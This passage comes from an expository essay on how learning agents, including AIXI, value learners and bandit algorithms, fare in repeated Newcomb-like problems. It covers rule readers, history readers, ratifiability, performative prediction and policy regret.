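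If the predictor also foresees the exploratory acts, perhaps because it has the seed of the agent's random number generator, the box is full on the first exploratory day. That rules out "always empty" and leaves "the contents match the act", so the agent switches to one-boxing after the trial. It then earns $1,000,000 on ordinary days and $1,000 on exploratory ones, or $990,010 on average. The agent has the same hypotheses and learns the same way in both versions, but it ends up poor only when it faces the weaker predictor.

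In the first version, the contents of the box match the agent's rule. No ordinary environment can represent this, since the box is full under one rule and empty under the other even when the agent's act is the same. Because the true environment is outside the hypothesis class, the outcome can depend on where the agent starts. Suppose the agent starts with one-boxing as its rule and reconsiders the rule every day. Each of its hypotheses allows a 1 per cent chance of error, so no single surprise can rule one out. The box is full at first, and exploratory two-boxing pays $1,001,000. After two such days the agent is confident enough in the hypothesis "always full" to change its rule to two-boxing. The next morning the box is empty, and this one failure sends the agent back to one-boxing. It repeats this cycle after each later exploratory day and averages about $990,000. The same agent would average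 $990 if it started with the 1,000-day trial of two-boxing.

### Trying out rules instead of acts

An agent that tries a single act learns what that act earns while its rule stays the same. To learn what a rule earns, it has to follow the rule long enough for the predictor to detect it. If it follows a one-boxing rule for ten days and a two-boxing rule for the next ten, it collects $10,000,000 and then $10,000, so it can compare the rules without knowing how the predictor works. If the box's contents depended only on the agent's age or education, the same trial would correctly show two-boxing ahead by $1,000 a day.

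The agent learns nothing from such trials if the predictor reads it only once, before the first day. The trials also take many rounds. An agent with two actions in each of ten situations has 20 combinations of situation and action to test but 1,024 deterministic policies. Noisy payoffs add to the number of rounds needed. Against a policy reader with an accuracy of 0.51, one-boxing is worth $19,000 more on average, but each payoff is either about $1 million or close to nothing, so the agent would need roughly 5,500 rounds under each rule before the gap was twice its standard error.

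Bell and colleagues note that in most earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems, the learner assigns values directly to policies. Such learners usually converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. A related method trains a model to predict expected payoff as a function of the policy. In principle this avoids the trouble, but they say it is not yet clear how practical it is.

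### AIXI and a simple predictor

AIXI, Hutter's idealised learner, can lose in the same way in a single round. Its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as inputs and produce its percepts, and a program's prior weight halves with every extra bit of length. Three kinds of program matter in Newcomb's problem, matching the three hypotheses above: those in which the box is already full, those in which it is already empty, and those in which the action determines the contents. AIXI runs every program with both actions, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more in any program with fixed contents. AIXI therefore one-boxes only if the programs that tie the contents to the action have a total weight above K/M, or 0.001.

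AIXI is uncomputable, so no predictor can compute what it does, but a simple predictor can still reason about it. If AIXI puts nearly all its weight on programs in which the opaque box's contents are fixed, it will take both boxes whatever it thinks the contents are. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty. Even if AIXI works this out and correctly expects an empty box, it still gets only $1,000.

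It is debatable whether AIXI would give the other programs so little weight. In Newcomb's problem it sees the opaque box's contents only after it acts, so its definition allows programs in which the action determines them. Such a program might be only a few bits longer than competing programs, and modest evidence could then make up the difference. If it were nine bits longer, its weight would be about 1/512, and AIXI would one-box even without that evidence.

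But the evidence AIXI will probably have may not favour these programs. Suppose that AIXI has watched the predictor play against 1,000 other agents, filling each box in advance and nearly always getting it right, while AIXI's own box stood in view, untouched. A short explanation is that the predictor is good at reasoning about agents and that boxes keep their contents. A program in which AIXI's own action determines the contents has to add a special case to this. AIXI can't distinguish the two explanations by two-boxing either, because both imply an empty box. It could only do so by one-boxing. If it one-boxed because of the nine-bit program, against a predictor that relied on the simple argument, it would find the box empty and drop the program, like the agent on its first exploratory day.

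AIXI's algorithm is a common cause of the prediction and the choice. AIXI's programs receive the action from outside, so none of them can represent this. Programs that make the box's contents depend on the action can still give the right payoffs, but only by treating the action as a cause of contents that were already fixed.

Adding random exploration would not fix this. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define an agent that, unlike AIXI, has no model of the environment. It predicts its own future reward after each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it acts at random with a small fixed probability. They prove that in the long run it comes within any chosen margin of the best possible value, provided its class of reward predictors contains the true one. But their proof covers only ordinary environments, so the guarantee does not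 extend to a predictor that knows the agent's usual rule but cannot foresee its random actions.

### What value learners can settle on

Much practical reinforcement learning resembles that agent more than it resembles AIXI. A value learner estimates how much reward each action will bring in each state, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues analysed what happens to such learners when the environment responds to the policy, for two ways of choosing actions. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries another. A softmax agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the estimated value and τ is a temperature, so it concentrates on the action with the highest estimate as the temperature falls.

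Let q(a; π) be the true expected reward of action a when the agent's policy is π. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest q under that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value learner's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. They assume that the probability of taking the action with the highest estimated value tends to 1, and that the estimates become accurate if the policy settles. Standard learning rules meet the accuracy condition in continuous problems as long as the agent never stops exploring. The result holds because, if the limiting policy took an action worse than some alternative under that policy, the estimates would eventually rank the alternative higher and the agent would move away from the policy.

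In their version of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing under any given policy, so always two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy. A policy that one-boxes with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average, so the ratifiable policy earns 5 and the best policy, always one-boxing, earns 10. A learner that converges therefore earns half of what it could have. The best policy also violates the Bellman optimality equation, which holds in every Markov decision process and requires the best policy to have the same value as the best action under it. Always one-boxing is worth 10, but two-boxing under that policy is worth 15.

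With the standard prizes of M = $1,000,000 and K = $1,000 and a policy reader of accuracy α, the loss is (2α − 1)M − K, which is $799,000 at α = 0.9 and zero at the threshold α = 0.5005.

Requiring a policy to be ratifiable doesn't always lower the agent's expected reward. In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, and this is also the best policy. A problem can also have several ratifiable policies with very different values. Suppose an agent plays a coordination game against an opponent who draws from the same policy, and each gets 2 if both play A, 1 if both play B and 0 otherwise. Always playing A, always playing B, and playing A with probability 1/3 are all strongly ratifiable, with expected rewards of 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively.

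An agent that stops exploring only has to satisfy a weaker condition, that all the actions it takes are equally good under its policy. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including always one-boxing, so an agent that never finds out what two-boxing would pay can converge to the best policy in Newcomb's problem. In other problems, even the weaker condition excludes the best policy. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions, where the agent takes the first with probability p. The first action gives a reward of 1 − 100(p − 1/2)², and the second gives 1 less. The best policy is p = 0.505, with an expected reward of about 0.5. Because the first action is always better by 1, no policy that mixes the two meets the weaker condition. The agent can converge only to p = 1, with a reward of −24, or to p = 0, with a reward of −25.

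### Agents that never settle

A continuous problem always has a strongly ratifiable policy, by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, but a learner may not reach one. An ε-greedy agent that never stops exploring cannot converge in Death in Damascus, because the only ratifiable policy gives both cities equal probability, and an ε-greedy agent always gives one of them a higher probability.

Softmax agents can mix their actions in any proportion, but their policies can also fail to converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions, the Repellor Problem, in which equal mixing is the only ratifiable policy. Each action's expected reward includes the probability of the next action in a cycle, plus an extra term that applies only near equal mixing. When the agent's policy comes close to equal mixing, learning pushes it away again. They prove that the policy almost surely never converges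 for any agent that keeps exploring, uses the same learning rate for all actions and responds ever more sharply to small differences in estimated value, as softmax agents do when their temperature falls to zero.

They also ran softmax agents on two problems. The first was Asymmetric Death in Damascus, the version where dying in Aleppo is worth 5. Its best policy, fleeing with probability 2/3, is also its only ratifiable one. The temperature at step n was n^(−c), so a larger c meant faster cooling. The researchers ran 20,000 trials for each c that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a trial as converged if, after 5,000 steps, the agent valued going to Aleppo at 5.5 or more. This cut-off separates the ratifiable policy, under which the true value is about 6.7, from always going to Aleppo, under which it is 5. The agents converged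 reliably when the cooling was slow enough. The curve of success rates had a kink at c = 0.5, which the researchers believe is real.

In Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors, the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the agent does, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Five softmax runs, with a temperature of 1/log t at step t, showed no sign of converging. Five ε-greedy runs with ε = 0.01 switched between moves in cycles that kept getting longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of agent can converge here, but ten runs are weak evidence about behaviour in the limit.

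In this game, the agent wins exactly as often as it loses, whatever its policy, so it averages −9 times its chance of winning. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which earns −3. Always playing rock leads to a draw every time and earns 0. An ε-greedy agent that currently favours one move earns about −0.09, so an agent that keeps switching its favoured move for ever does far better than one that converges to the ratifiable policy.

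Action frequencies can converge even when the policy doesn't. Bell and colleagues show that if an agent explores less and less in a problem with one state, all actions with a positive long-run frequency must have the same value, where an action's value is measured when the agent always plays it. In their Newcomb problem those values are 10 and 5, so one of the two actions must have a long-run frequency of zero, but their conditions don't determine which.

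One-boxing can take over. Suppose an ε-greedy agent estimates each action's value by its average past reward, and has one-boxed long enough to value one-boxing at about 10. An exploratory try at two-boxing pays 15, so the agent switches. The predictor responds to the new policy, two-boxing now pays 5, and its average falls to 10 or below within a round or two, so the agent switches back. As exploration dies away, these episodes become rarer and the agent's average reward approaches 10. The policy never converges, which looks like a failure of learning, but the agent earns more than it would by settling on two-boxing. An agent that starts out two-boxing gets 0 from each exploratory try at one-boxing and keeps earning 5.

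### Committing first

Game theory has a similar gap between what a player gets in a Nash equilibrium, when players choose at the same time, and what the player can get by committing first. In a Stackelberg game, a leader chooses a strategy by anticipating how a follower will respond after seeing it.

Newcomb's problem becomes a game if the predictor gets a reward for being right. Two-boxing is better for the agent against any fixed prediction, so in the only Nash equilibrium the agent two-boxes, the predictor expects it, and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent moves first instead, she commits to one-boxing and gets $1,000,000. She may be uncertain which of these games she is in. *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber, 2016) models the problem as a game in which the agent assigns a probability to the predictor moving after her, and one-boxes if that probability exceeds a threshold.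 In the simplest version, one-boxing is better when rM > K, where r is that probability, M is $1,000,000 and K is $1,000.

Ratifiable policies correspond to the Nash side of this comparison. Bell and colleagues point out that in a symmetric game against an opponent who follows the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. The best policy corresponds to the leader's commitment. The parallel isn't exact, because a follower in a game gives its best response, while a policy-dependent environment can respond in any way. Bell and colleagues give the example of human drivers around a self-driving car, most of whom don't calculate rationally about small chances of a crash and work from a simplified picture of how the car behaves.

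Statisticians study the same gap in forecasts that change what they forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced the terms "performatively stable" for a model that is the best one for the data that arise when people respond to it, and "performatively optimal" for the model with the lowest error once people have responded to it. Suppose an agency announces a probability θ that a new shop will survive its first year, and the announcement influences customers and lenders so that the actual probability is 0.3 + 0.5θ. If the agency keeps replacing its forecast with the survival rate it observes, it ends up at θ = 0.6, where the forecast is exactly right and the average squared error is 0.24. If it announces θ = 1, the shop survives with probability 0.8 and the average squared error is only 0.20. Later work, such as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic,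 2021), looks for the optimum by first estimating how the data depend on the model, which is the equivalent of trying out rules.

The stable forecast is calibrated, unlike the optimal one. The agent who always finds an empty box is in the same position as the agency at 0.6. Its beliefs are accurate for the situation its rule brings about, but its data contain no evidence of the better situation.

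### Models that include the agent

An agent could use a model in which the prediction depends on how it decides, instead of trying out rules. Everitt and colleagues compare three rules for an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment with a hidden state s, which may contain information about the agent. The rules differ in what the agent treats as evidence about s before it receives its next percept e. Here h is the history, a the next action and π the policy the agent will follow from now on.

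| Rule | Probability of the next percept | Evidence about the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Σ P(s \| h) · P(e \| s, h, a) | past actions and percepts |
| Action-evidential | Σ P(s \| h, a) · P(e \| s, h, a) | the past and the next action |
| Policy-evidential | Σ P(s \| h, π) · P(e \| s, h, π) | the past and everything the agent would do later |

Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on all the agent's future actions gives the same forecast as intervening on the next one. The agent learns nothing about the hidden state from an intervention, so there is no separate policy-causal rule.

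In one of their examples, the agent can first pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will cost it another $2,000 if it two-boxes. Both evidential agents expect to one-box anyway and don't sign. A causal agent signs if the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction, because the contract makes one-boxing the better act and the predictor will foresee this, so the agent ends up with $700,000. If the predictor has already made its prediction, the causal agent doesn't sign and gets $1,000.

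A second example lets the agent look into the opaque box before choosing. The causal agent doesn't care whether it looks, since it will take both boxes either way. The evidential agents avoid looking, because they would take both boxes after seeing the contents.

The two evidential rules lead to different choices in a version of the toxoplasmosis problem. Half the agents have the parasite, which lowers their payoff by 10. A doctor can remove it for a fee of 4, so the visit is worthwhile if the probability of infection is above 0.4. Later the agent may meet a kitten, which infected agents are more likely to pet. An action-evidential agent goes to the doctor. A policy-evidential agent takes the fact that it would not pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it stays at home and misses a worthwhile treatment without gaining anything. The agent's health is exogenous here, and the causal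 rule treats it correctly.

Evidential reasoning alone would not lead the agent with the three hypotheses to one-box. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent already has an accurate model of how the hidden state relates to its actions. If the agent instead estimated the chance of a full box after one-boxing from its own records, its only cases of one-boxing would be exploratory, and the box was empty in all of them. It would therefore still two-box. To do better, its model has to distinguish exploratory acts from acts that follow its rule.

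The joint models that Meulemans and colleagues proposed in November 2025 can represent this distinction. Each hypothesis is a whole universe with the agent in it, so the agent learns about itself and its surroundings together. The agent's prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because similar agents can share much of their code. The prior therefore makes it likely that the agent resembles whatever predicts it. A universe can also include the common cause of choice and prediction, which AIXI's programs have to leave out.

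If the true universe is in the class, such agents provably come to play approximately a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. A policy can meet this condition without earning the most money. For example, an agent that knows it nearly always two-boxes may conclude that if it one-boxes, it must be exploring, and the box is therefore empty. Two-boxing is then the best policy by its own beliefs, and those beliefs are true.

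### Are the contents not already fixed?

The main argument for two-boxing, that the box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, is also a serious argument for treating the predictor as exogenous. A model in which the act determines the contents gets the causes wrong, even if using it leads to more money. In the toxoplasmosis case, agents who refuse to pet a cat because petting is correlated with infection give up a pleasure without doing anything to prevent infection. On this view, one-boxers are rich because the predictor rewards people of a certain kind, and their wealth doesn't show that they chose well.

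Pollock (2009), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, argues that the standard arguments for one-boxing and for two-boxing are both incomplete, and that attempts to complete them rely on incorrect principles of rational choice. He argues that considering how the predictor makes its prediction leads to a more complete argument, which supports a form of causal decision theory. This is clearly right for a predictor that uses only background traits such as age.

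The case is harder if the prediction depends on the agent's way of deciding. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that someone who has concluded that she will two-box has no intelligible aim that could justify it, because her only candidate is to get more than she would by one-boxing, and this compares her payoff with that of a choice she does not expect to make. A causal decision theorist can answer that every choice involves such comparisons, and that $1,000 is better than nothing if the box is empty. The objection is persuasive only to those who already doubt that this is the right comparison.

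*Notes on can you control the past* questions what the agent is. It describes a weak predictor, Omicron, that cannot foresee the details of what a person will do but can easily tell whether she will one-box. The whole person did not exist in any form when Omicron filled the box, but her way of deciding simple problems may well have. On this account, the box is full because that decision procedure one-boxes, and she uses the same procedure when she chooses. The causal argument is then right that her act comes too late to affect the contents, but wrong to conclude that nothing about how she decides could have affected them. This reply needs only a predictor as limited as Omicron, which has to get just one coarse fact about the procedure right.

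The causal defence doesn't cover the agent who finds an empty box every day. The contents of today's box are fixed, but the rule that the predictor reads tomorrow morning will affect what goes into tomorrow's box. A causal agent that knew this would have a causal reason to change its rule tonight. It would also have a reason to bind itself to the new rule, like the agent that signs the contract, because tomorrow it will again be tempted by the extra $1,000. The agent in the example cannot reason this way, because its rule doesn't affect the box under any of its three hypotheses. Its mistake is in its model of the world, and it is as much a mistake under causal decision theory as under evidential decision theory.

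## Predictors that learn from the agent's past choices

The agent that found an empty box every day learned nothing useful from its experiments, because the predictor read its rule and ignored its exploratory acts. An agent can learn more easily about a history reader, which sees only past choices. The history reader records an exploratory act like any other choice, and the record changes what the predictor does next, so the agent can observe the effect.

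A history reader is an ordinary environment, and the agent can model it as a Markov decision process. The state is the predictor's memory, which is whatever it has kept from earlier rounds. The memory determines the probability that the opaque box is full, and each choice changes the memory. A Bayesian agent can learn this model only if the predictor takes little enough computation to be in the agent's hypothesis class. A predictor that retrained a huge statistical model on the agent's record every night would still be an ordinary environment, but an agent that couldn't run the training might have no accurate hypothesis about it.

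### A predictor that expects a repeat

The simplest history reader expects the agent to do whatever it did last time. Its memory is one bit, so the model has two states:

| Last choice | One-boxing now | Two-boxing now |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxed, so the box is full | $1,000,000, and the next box is full | $1,001,000, and the next box is empty |
| Two-boxed, so the box is empty | $0, and the next box is full | $1,000, and the next box is empty |

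Whether the box is full or empty, two-boxing pays K = $1,000 more in the current round, as in the causal argument. But one-boxing puts M = $1,000,000 in the next round's box, which an agent with discount factor γ values at γM today. One-boxing is therefore optimal in both states if γM > K, which with these prizes means γ > 0.001. At γ = 0.9, an agent that starts with an empty box gets a discounted total of $9,000,000 by always one-boxing and $10,000 by always two-boxing.

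If a fault reverses the prediction with probability 1 − α, the next box is full with probability α after one-boxing and 1 − α after two-boxing, so the condition becomes γ(2α − 1)M > K. At α = 0.9, γ must exceed 0.00125. At α = 0.51 it must exceed 0.05, and at α = 0.501 it must exceed 0.5. As γ approaches 1, the condition approaches the action reader's, α > 0.5005, so a very patient agent needs almost the same accuracy whether the predictor reads its current choice or copies its last one.

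The agent does have to look at least one round ahead. Suppose it one-boxes on a random 1 per cent of days, two-boxes on the rest, and values each action by averaging the payoffs it has received from it. The box is full on the day after each one-boxing, which is 1 per cent of days, and on those days the agent usually two-boxes. Two-boxing therefore averages $11,000 and one-boxing $10,000. The agent credits the million to the two-boxing that collected it, although the previous day's one-boxing put it there. A learner avoids this mistake if it keeps separate estimates for a full box and an empty box, and counts the value of the state each action leads to.

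### Slow predictors

Suppose instead that the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of one-boxing in the last k rounds. Each one-boxing choice then adds M/k to the expected prize in each of the next k rounds. The discounted value of this is

(M/k)(γ + γ² + … + γᵏ) = (M/k) · γ(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ),

and the agent should one-box if it exceeds K. At γ = 0.9 and k = 1,000, one-boxing adds about $9,000 to later prizes and costs $1,000 now, so the agent one-boxes. At k = 10,000 it adds only about $900, so the agent two-boxes. The switch comes at a k of about 9,000. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, would still one-box at k = 10,000, where each choice is worth about $9,900 to it, but not at k = 100,000.

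Suppose the agent with γ = 0.9 and k = 10,000 has always one-boxed so far. Its discounted total is $10,000,000 if it one-boxes for ever and $10,001,000 if it two-boxes for ever, so it two-boxes. The chance of a full box then falls by one in ten thousand each round, and after 10,000 rounds the agent earns $1,000 a round instead of $1,000,000. Even then it keeps two-boxing, because with no one-boxing left in its record, one-boxing for ever is worth $9,000 to it and two-boxing for ever is worth $10,000.

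This agent's model is correct, so it accurately forecasts its payoffs, including the million a round it could have 10,000 rounds later, and it chooses the best policy for its discount factor. The agent with the three hypotheses, by contrast, had a false model and would have changed its rule if it had known how the predictor worked.

### Predictors with a threshold

A history reader can also use a threshold. Suppose it fills the box if at least half of the agent's last ten choices were one-boxing. An agent that always one-boxes gets $1,000,000 a round. An agent that alternates between one-boxing and two-boxing also always finds the box full, because any ten consecutive rounds include exactly five one-boxing choices. It gets an extra $1,000 every second round, so it averages $1,000,500. No policy has a higher long-run average, because two-boxing more than half the time would sometimes leave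 the box empty.

The coarse policy reader described earlier, which fills the box if the agent's probability of one-boxing is at least 0.5, allows the same best payoff as the history reader, but the agent gets it by randomising. Randomising works less well against the history reader. If the agent one-boxes on the flip of a fair coin, at least five of its last ten choices are one-boxing only 62 per cent of the time, and it averages about $623,500. The history reader responds to the agent's actual choices, so the agent does better to arrange them than to leave them to chance.

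How much an agent loses by a mistake depends on which choices are in the predictor's memory. If an alternating agent two-boxes once when it should have one-boxed, it finds the next box empty, but if it then one-boxes, the box after that is full. An agent that two-boxes five times in a row and then one-boxes five times also averages $1,000,500. But if it two-boxes a sixth time before switching to one-boxing, its next five boxes are empty, because at first each new one-boxing choice only replaces an older one-boxing choice that drops out of the record.

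### Does impatience excuse two-boxing?

Kosoy and Abram Demski debated a repeated Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is much slower than the agent. Demski worried that a learning agent might settle on two-boxing, or might never settle. While the agent two-boxes, it would expect more from one-boxing under a model in which it controls the predictor. Once it one-boxes, it would expect an extra $1,000 from two-boxing under a model in which it doesn't control the predictor.

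Kosoy replied that the answer depends on what information the predictor uses. If it learns from the agent's past choices, a weak predictor lies entirely inside the agent's prior. The agent will learn that one-boxing for long enough makes the predictor fill the box, so it will come to one-box. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, the agent will come to two-box.

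Demski's worry is resolved for predictors that learn from the agent's past choices. Today's choice doesn't affect today's box but does affect later ones, so each of the models the agent is drawn to is half right. The agent in the earlier example cycled between rules because none of its hypotheses was true, whereas here a true hypothesis is available and the evidence will favour it.

Demski then supposed that the rounds are far enough apart for the agent to care more about $1,000 now than about the next prize. For example, if the rounds were more than 687 days apart, an agent with a daily discount factor of 0.99 would two-box against the predictor that expects it to repeat its last choice. Demski said that in each round such an agent may prefer to two-box but wish it had been the kind of agent that predictably one-boxes, and that it would bind itself to one-box next time if it could. He compared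 this with hyperbolic discounting, where people make plans that they predictably abandon.

Kosoy's answer was that this agent should two-box, because it prefers a small gain now to a large one later. If it could make a commitment that the predictor can see, it would do so, taking two boxes now and still finding the next box full. She also doubted that such agents matter much for a theory of learning, because an agent that starts out ignorant needs time to learn, which a steep discounter doesn't have. When she says that an agent converges to one-boxing, she means that it does so as γ approaches 1, not that an agent with a fixed γ eventually does so.

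If the predictor sees only past choices, Kosoy is right. The agent has no wish to be bound, because the predictor can't see a promise to one-box next time until the agent keeps it. Keeping it would cost K next round and bring M the round after. Both are one round further away than in today's choice, so the comparison is the same. Demski accepted that a steep discounter should two-box if the predictor's first guess is fixed or random.

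His remaining disagreement concerns a predictor that is likely to be right in the first round. Suppose the agent and the predictor have each other's source code and some time to think before they start. A slow predictor could use that time to work through smaller problems of the same kind, see what the agent's program does in them, and learn from the results as it would from past rounds. The agent could prepare in the same way. Demski compares this to chess, where a program that knows the rules can become strong by playing against itself, so it is limited by thinking time rather than by a lack of real games. If reasoning about similar problems can stand in for past rounds, an agent that one-boxes in those problems gets its million in the first round, however steeply it discounts future rewards.

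Kosoy asked how the agent would know that the predictor gets the first round right. The agent would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors one after another, and then it would also learn that one-boxing leads to full boxes. Similarly, she would study a population of learning agents that meet in pairs for one-shot games and can read each other's code. They could learn from experience how to reason about code, so the theory would not need to build formal logic into them.

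Much of the disagreement between Kosoy and Demski comes from their having different predictors in mind. A predictor that learns from imagined rounds doesn't count as an ordinary environment, because two policies can agree in every real round but differ in the imagined ones, and the predictor may then treat them differently after the same history and action. Kosoy's argument applies only when there are real rounds, whether with one predictor or many. It doesn't cover a one-off case with no past, such as the agent simulates predictor problem. Demski suggests that the agent in that problem should learn to decide early.

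Demski also asked about the last Newcomb problem an agent expects to face. The agent two-boxes there because its choice can't affect any later prediction, and even a slow predictor might anticipate this. The agent then has no reason to one-box in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. This argument requires a predictor that anticipates the last round. The predictor that expects the agent to repeat its previous choice does not, so over ten rounds that start with a full box, the agent one-boxes nine times, two-boxes in the last round and collects $10,001,000.

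### Regret that counts the predictor's reaction

Learning theorists judge a learner by its regret, which is how much less it earned than it would have earned with the best alternative from some list. The usual measure, external regret, compares the learner with the best single action and leaves the opponent's behaviour as it was. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this comparison loses its meaning if the opponent reacts to the learner. It describes an impossible situation where the opponent responds to the learner's actual choices while the learner secretly makes different ones. They propose policy regret instead, in which the learner plays the alternative from the start and the opponent responds to that. If uₜ is the payoff in round t as a function of all choices so far,

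external regret = max over a of Σ [uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)]

policy regret = max over a of Σ [uₜ(a, …, a) − uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)]

Suppose an agent plays 1,000 rounds against the predictor that expects a repeat, starting with an empty box. If it always two-boxes, it earns $1,000,000. Its external regret is zero, because the box was empty every time and one-boxing would have paid nothing. Its policy regret is $998,000,000, because always one-boxing would have earned $999,000,000. An agent that always one-boxes has no policy regret, but its external regret is $1,000,000, because it left $1,000 in the transparent box every round.

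No agent can keep both kinds of regret low here. If it one-boxes in n of T rounds, its external regret is Kn and its policy regret is about (M − K)(T − n), so at least one of them grows in proportion to T. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, proved that such conflicts can arise against opponents that remember two or more rounds. In their example, if the learner's last two actions were the same, repeating that action pays 1/2 and switching pays 1. If the last two differed, any action pays 0. The best policy is to play the same action every time, but in every round a learner doing so would have got twice as much by switching.

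They also show that the conflict disappears in games where both players use stable learning algorithms, whose behaviour hardly changes when the other side's last few moves change. In these games, low external regret implies low policy regret. But this result compares the learner with one that switched only in the last m rounds, where m is small relative to T. A stable predictor that has learned from years of the agent's two-boxing won't fill the box after m rounds of one-boxing, so the agent has no policy regret by this standard, even though it has earned nearly a million less per round than an agent that one-boxed from the beginning.

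### What bounded memory buys

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an opponent that remembers only the learner's first action. Any learner has some action that it takes first with positive probability p. If it does, the opponent gives it the largest possible loss in every round, whatever it does later. In units of that loss, the learner's expected policy regret over T rounds is at least pT, while its external regret is zero.

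If the opponent's payoffs depend only on the current action and the previous m actions, an agent can control its policy regret. It divides the rounds into batches longer than m, repeats one action throughout each batch, and gives the average payoff to an ordinary learning algorithm as if the batch were a single round. Choices from earlier batches affect only the first m rounds of a batch. With two actions and a million rounds, the suggested batch length is about 47. Against the predictor that expects a repeat, a batch of one-boxing then averages at least $978,000 and a batch of two-boxing at most about $22,300, so the two are easy to distinguish. Trying out a rule for ten days at a time, as described earlier, works for the same reason.

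The bound on policy regret is proportional to (m + 1)T^(2/3), so regret per round approaches zero as T grows. Dekel and colleagues later showed that the rate T^(2/3) cannot be improved in general, though a learner can achieve √T against an opponent without memory. With two actions, the main term of the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 13,000 rounds if the memory length m is 10, and after about ten trillion if m is 10,000. A learner that knows m can reduce the bound's dependence on it by ignoring the first m rounds of each batch.

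This guarantee compares the learner only with agents that repeat a single action. Against the threshold predictor, an agent that always one-boxes meets that standard perfectly but earns $500 a round less than one that alternates. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) uses a stricter standard, which compares the learner with every possible sequence of actions. In one of its examples, there are two actions, and each has a loss of 1 if the learner also took it in the previous round and 0 otherwise. Alternating never incurs a loss, while repeating either action incurs one in almost every round. But a learner that repeats one action has no policy regret against constant actions, because repeating the other would have led to the same total loss.

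The stricter standard can be out of reach even when the opponent's memory is short and its rule never changes. Suppose a predictor fills the box only if the agent's last 20 choices match a secret pattern. This is an ordinary environment with 2²⁰ states, but the agent has to find the pattern by roughly trial and error, which takes on the order of a million rounds. Malik and colleagues show that this difficulty goes away if an action's payoff depends only on how often the learner has taken it recently, not on the order. The slow and threshold predictors have this form once there are enough past rounds to fill their memory. Without noise, an agent could see every case of the threshold predictor by two-boxing eleven times in a row and then one-boxing eleven times. For payoffs of this form in general, Malik and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret grows as mK′√T, where K′ is the number of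 actions and m now includes the current round.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, let the opponent respond to the learner's whole policy, including the current one, so their results also bear on policy readers. The learner plays T episodes of several steps each, and what it can achieve depends on how the opponent responds:

| Opponent | Policy regret |
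|---|---|
| Remembers all past policies | Can grow in proportion to T for any learner |
| Has a short memory, but its response rule changes over time | Can stay high for a number of episodes exponential in their length |
| Has a short memory and a fixed rule | Can grow with the number of policies open to the learner, which may be astronomical |
| Has a short memory and a fixed rule, and responds similarly to similar policies | Can be kept to about √T |

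The condition in the last row resembles the continuity that Bell and colleagues needed for a best policy to exist. It lets the learner judge a policy by trying similar ones.

### Predictors that forgive and predictors that don't

A limit on memory guarantees that the opponent forgets the agent's mistakes. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) state a more general requirement for ordinary environments and agents that care about their long-run average reward. Roughly, an environment is recoverable if, after any finite history, the agent can still reach the best long-run average. It is value-stable if the agent can also recover quickly enough that the total reward lost to k bad choices grows more slowly than k.

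They prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best average reward in every one of them. If the environments are only recoverable, a single policy can still come as close as desired to the best average again and again, but it may fall back in between. The policy in the proof acts on a working hypothesis until its average reward is close to what the hypothesis predicts. It then switches to a hypothesis that predicts a higher average and acts on that one until it either gets the reward or the evidence rules the hypothesis out. A two-boxing agent that worked this way would one-box for a long stretch rather than a day.

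Any predictor whose memory covers only the last k rounds is value-stable, because the agent can replace its whole record in k rounds. The cost of recovery may be large, but it is fixed. With the slow predictor, where k = 1,000, an agent with the worst possible record gives up about $500 million on average while it rebuilds its reputation, however long it has been two-boxing.

A predictor that uses the share of one-boxing among all past rounds is recoverable but not value-stable. After 1,000 rounds of two-boxing, 1,000 rounds of one-boxing raise the chance of a full box only to one half. After a million rounds of two-boxing, reaching one half takes a million rounds of one-boxing. If the agent keeps one-boxing, its long-run average payoff still climbs towards $1,000,000, but the money it loses because of its past choices grows in proportion to the number of those choices.

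Ryabko and Hutter give an example of how slow forgiveness can prevent learning. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 0, except in infinitely many environments where it eventually gives 2. It does so only after the agent has taken the first action at least n times, where n depends on the environment and can be any number, and has then taken the second action in an unbroken run longer than the total number of times it has taken the first. An agent that is to exploit all of these environments must keep testing the second action in such runs forever. Each time it completes a test, it has taken the second action in more than half of all rounds so far. If the second action always gives 0, the agent's average reward repeatedly falls below one half, when it could have been 1.

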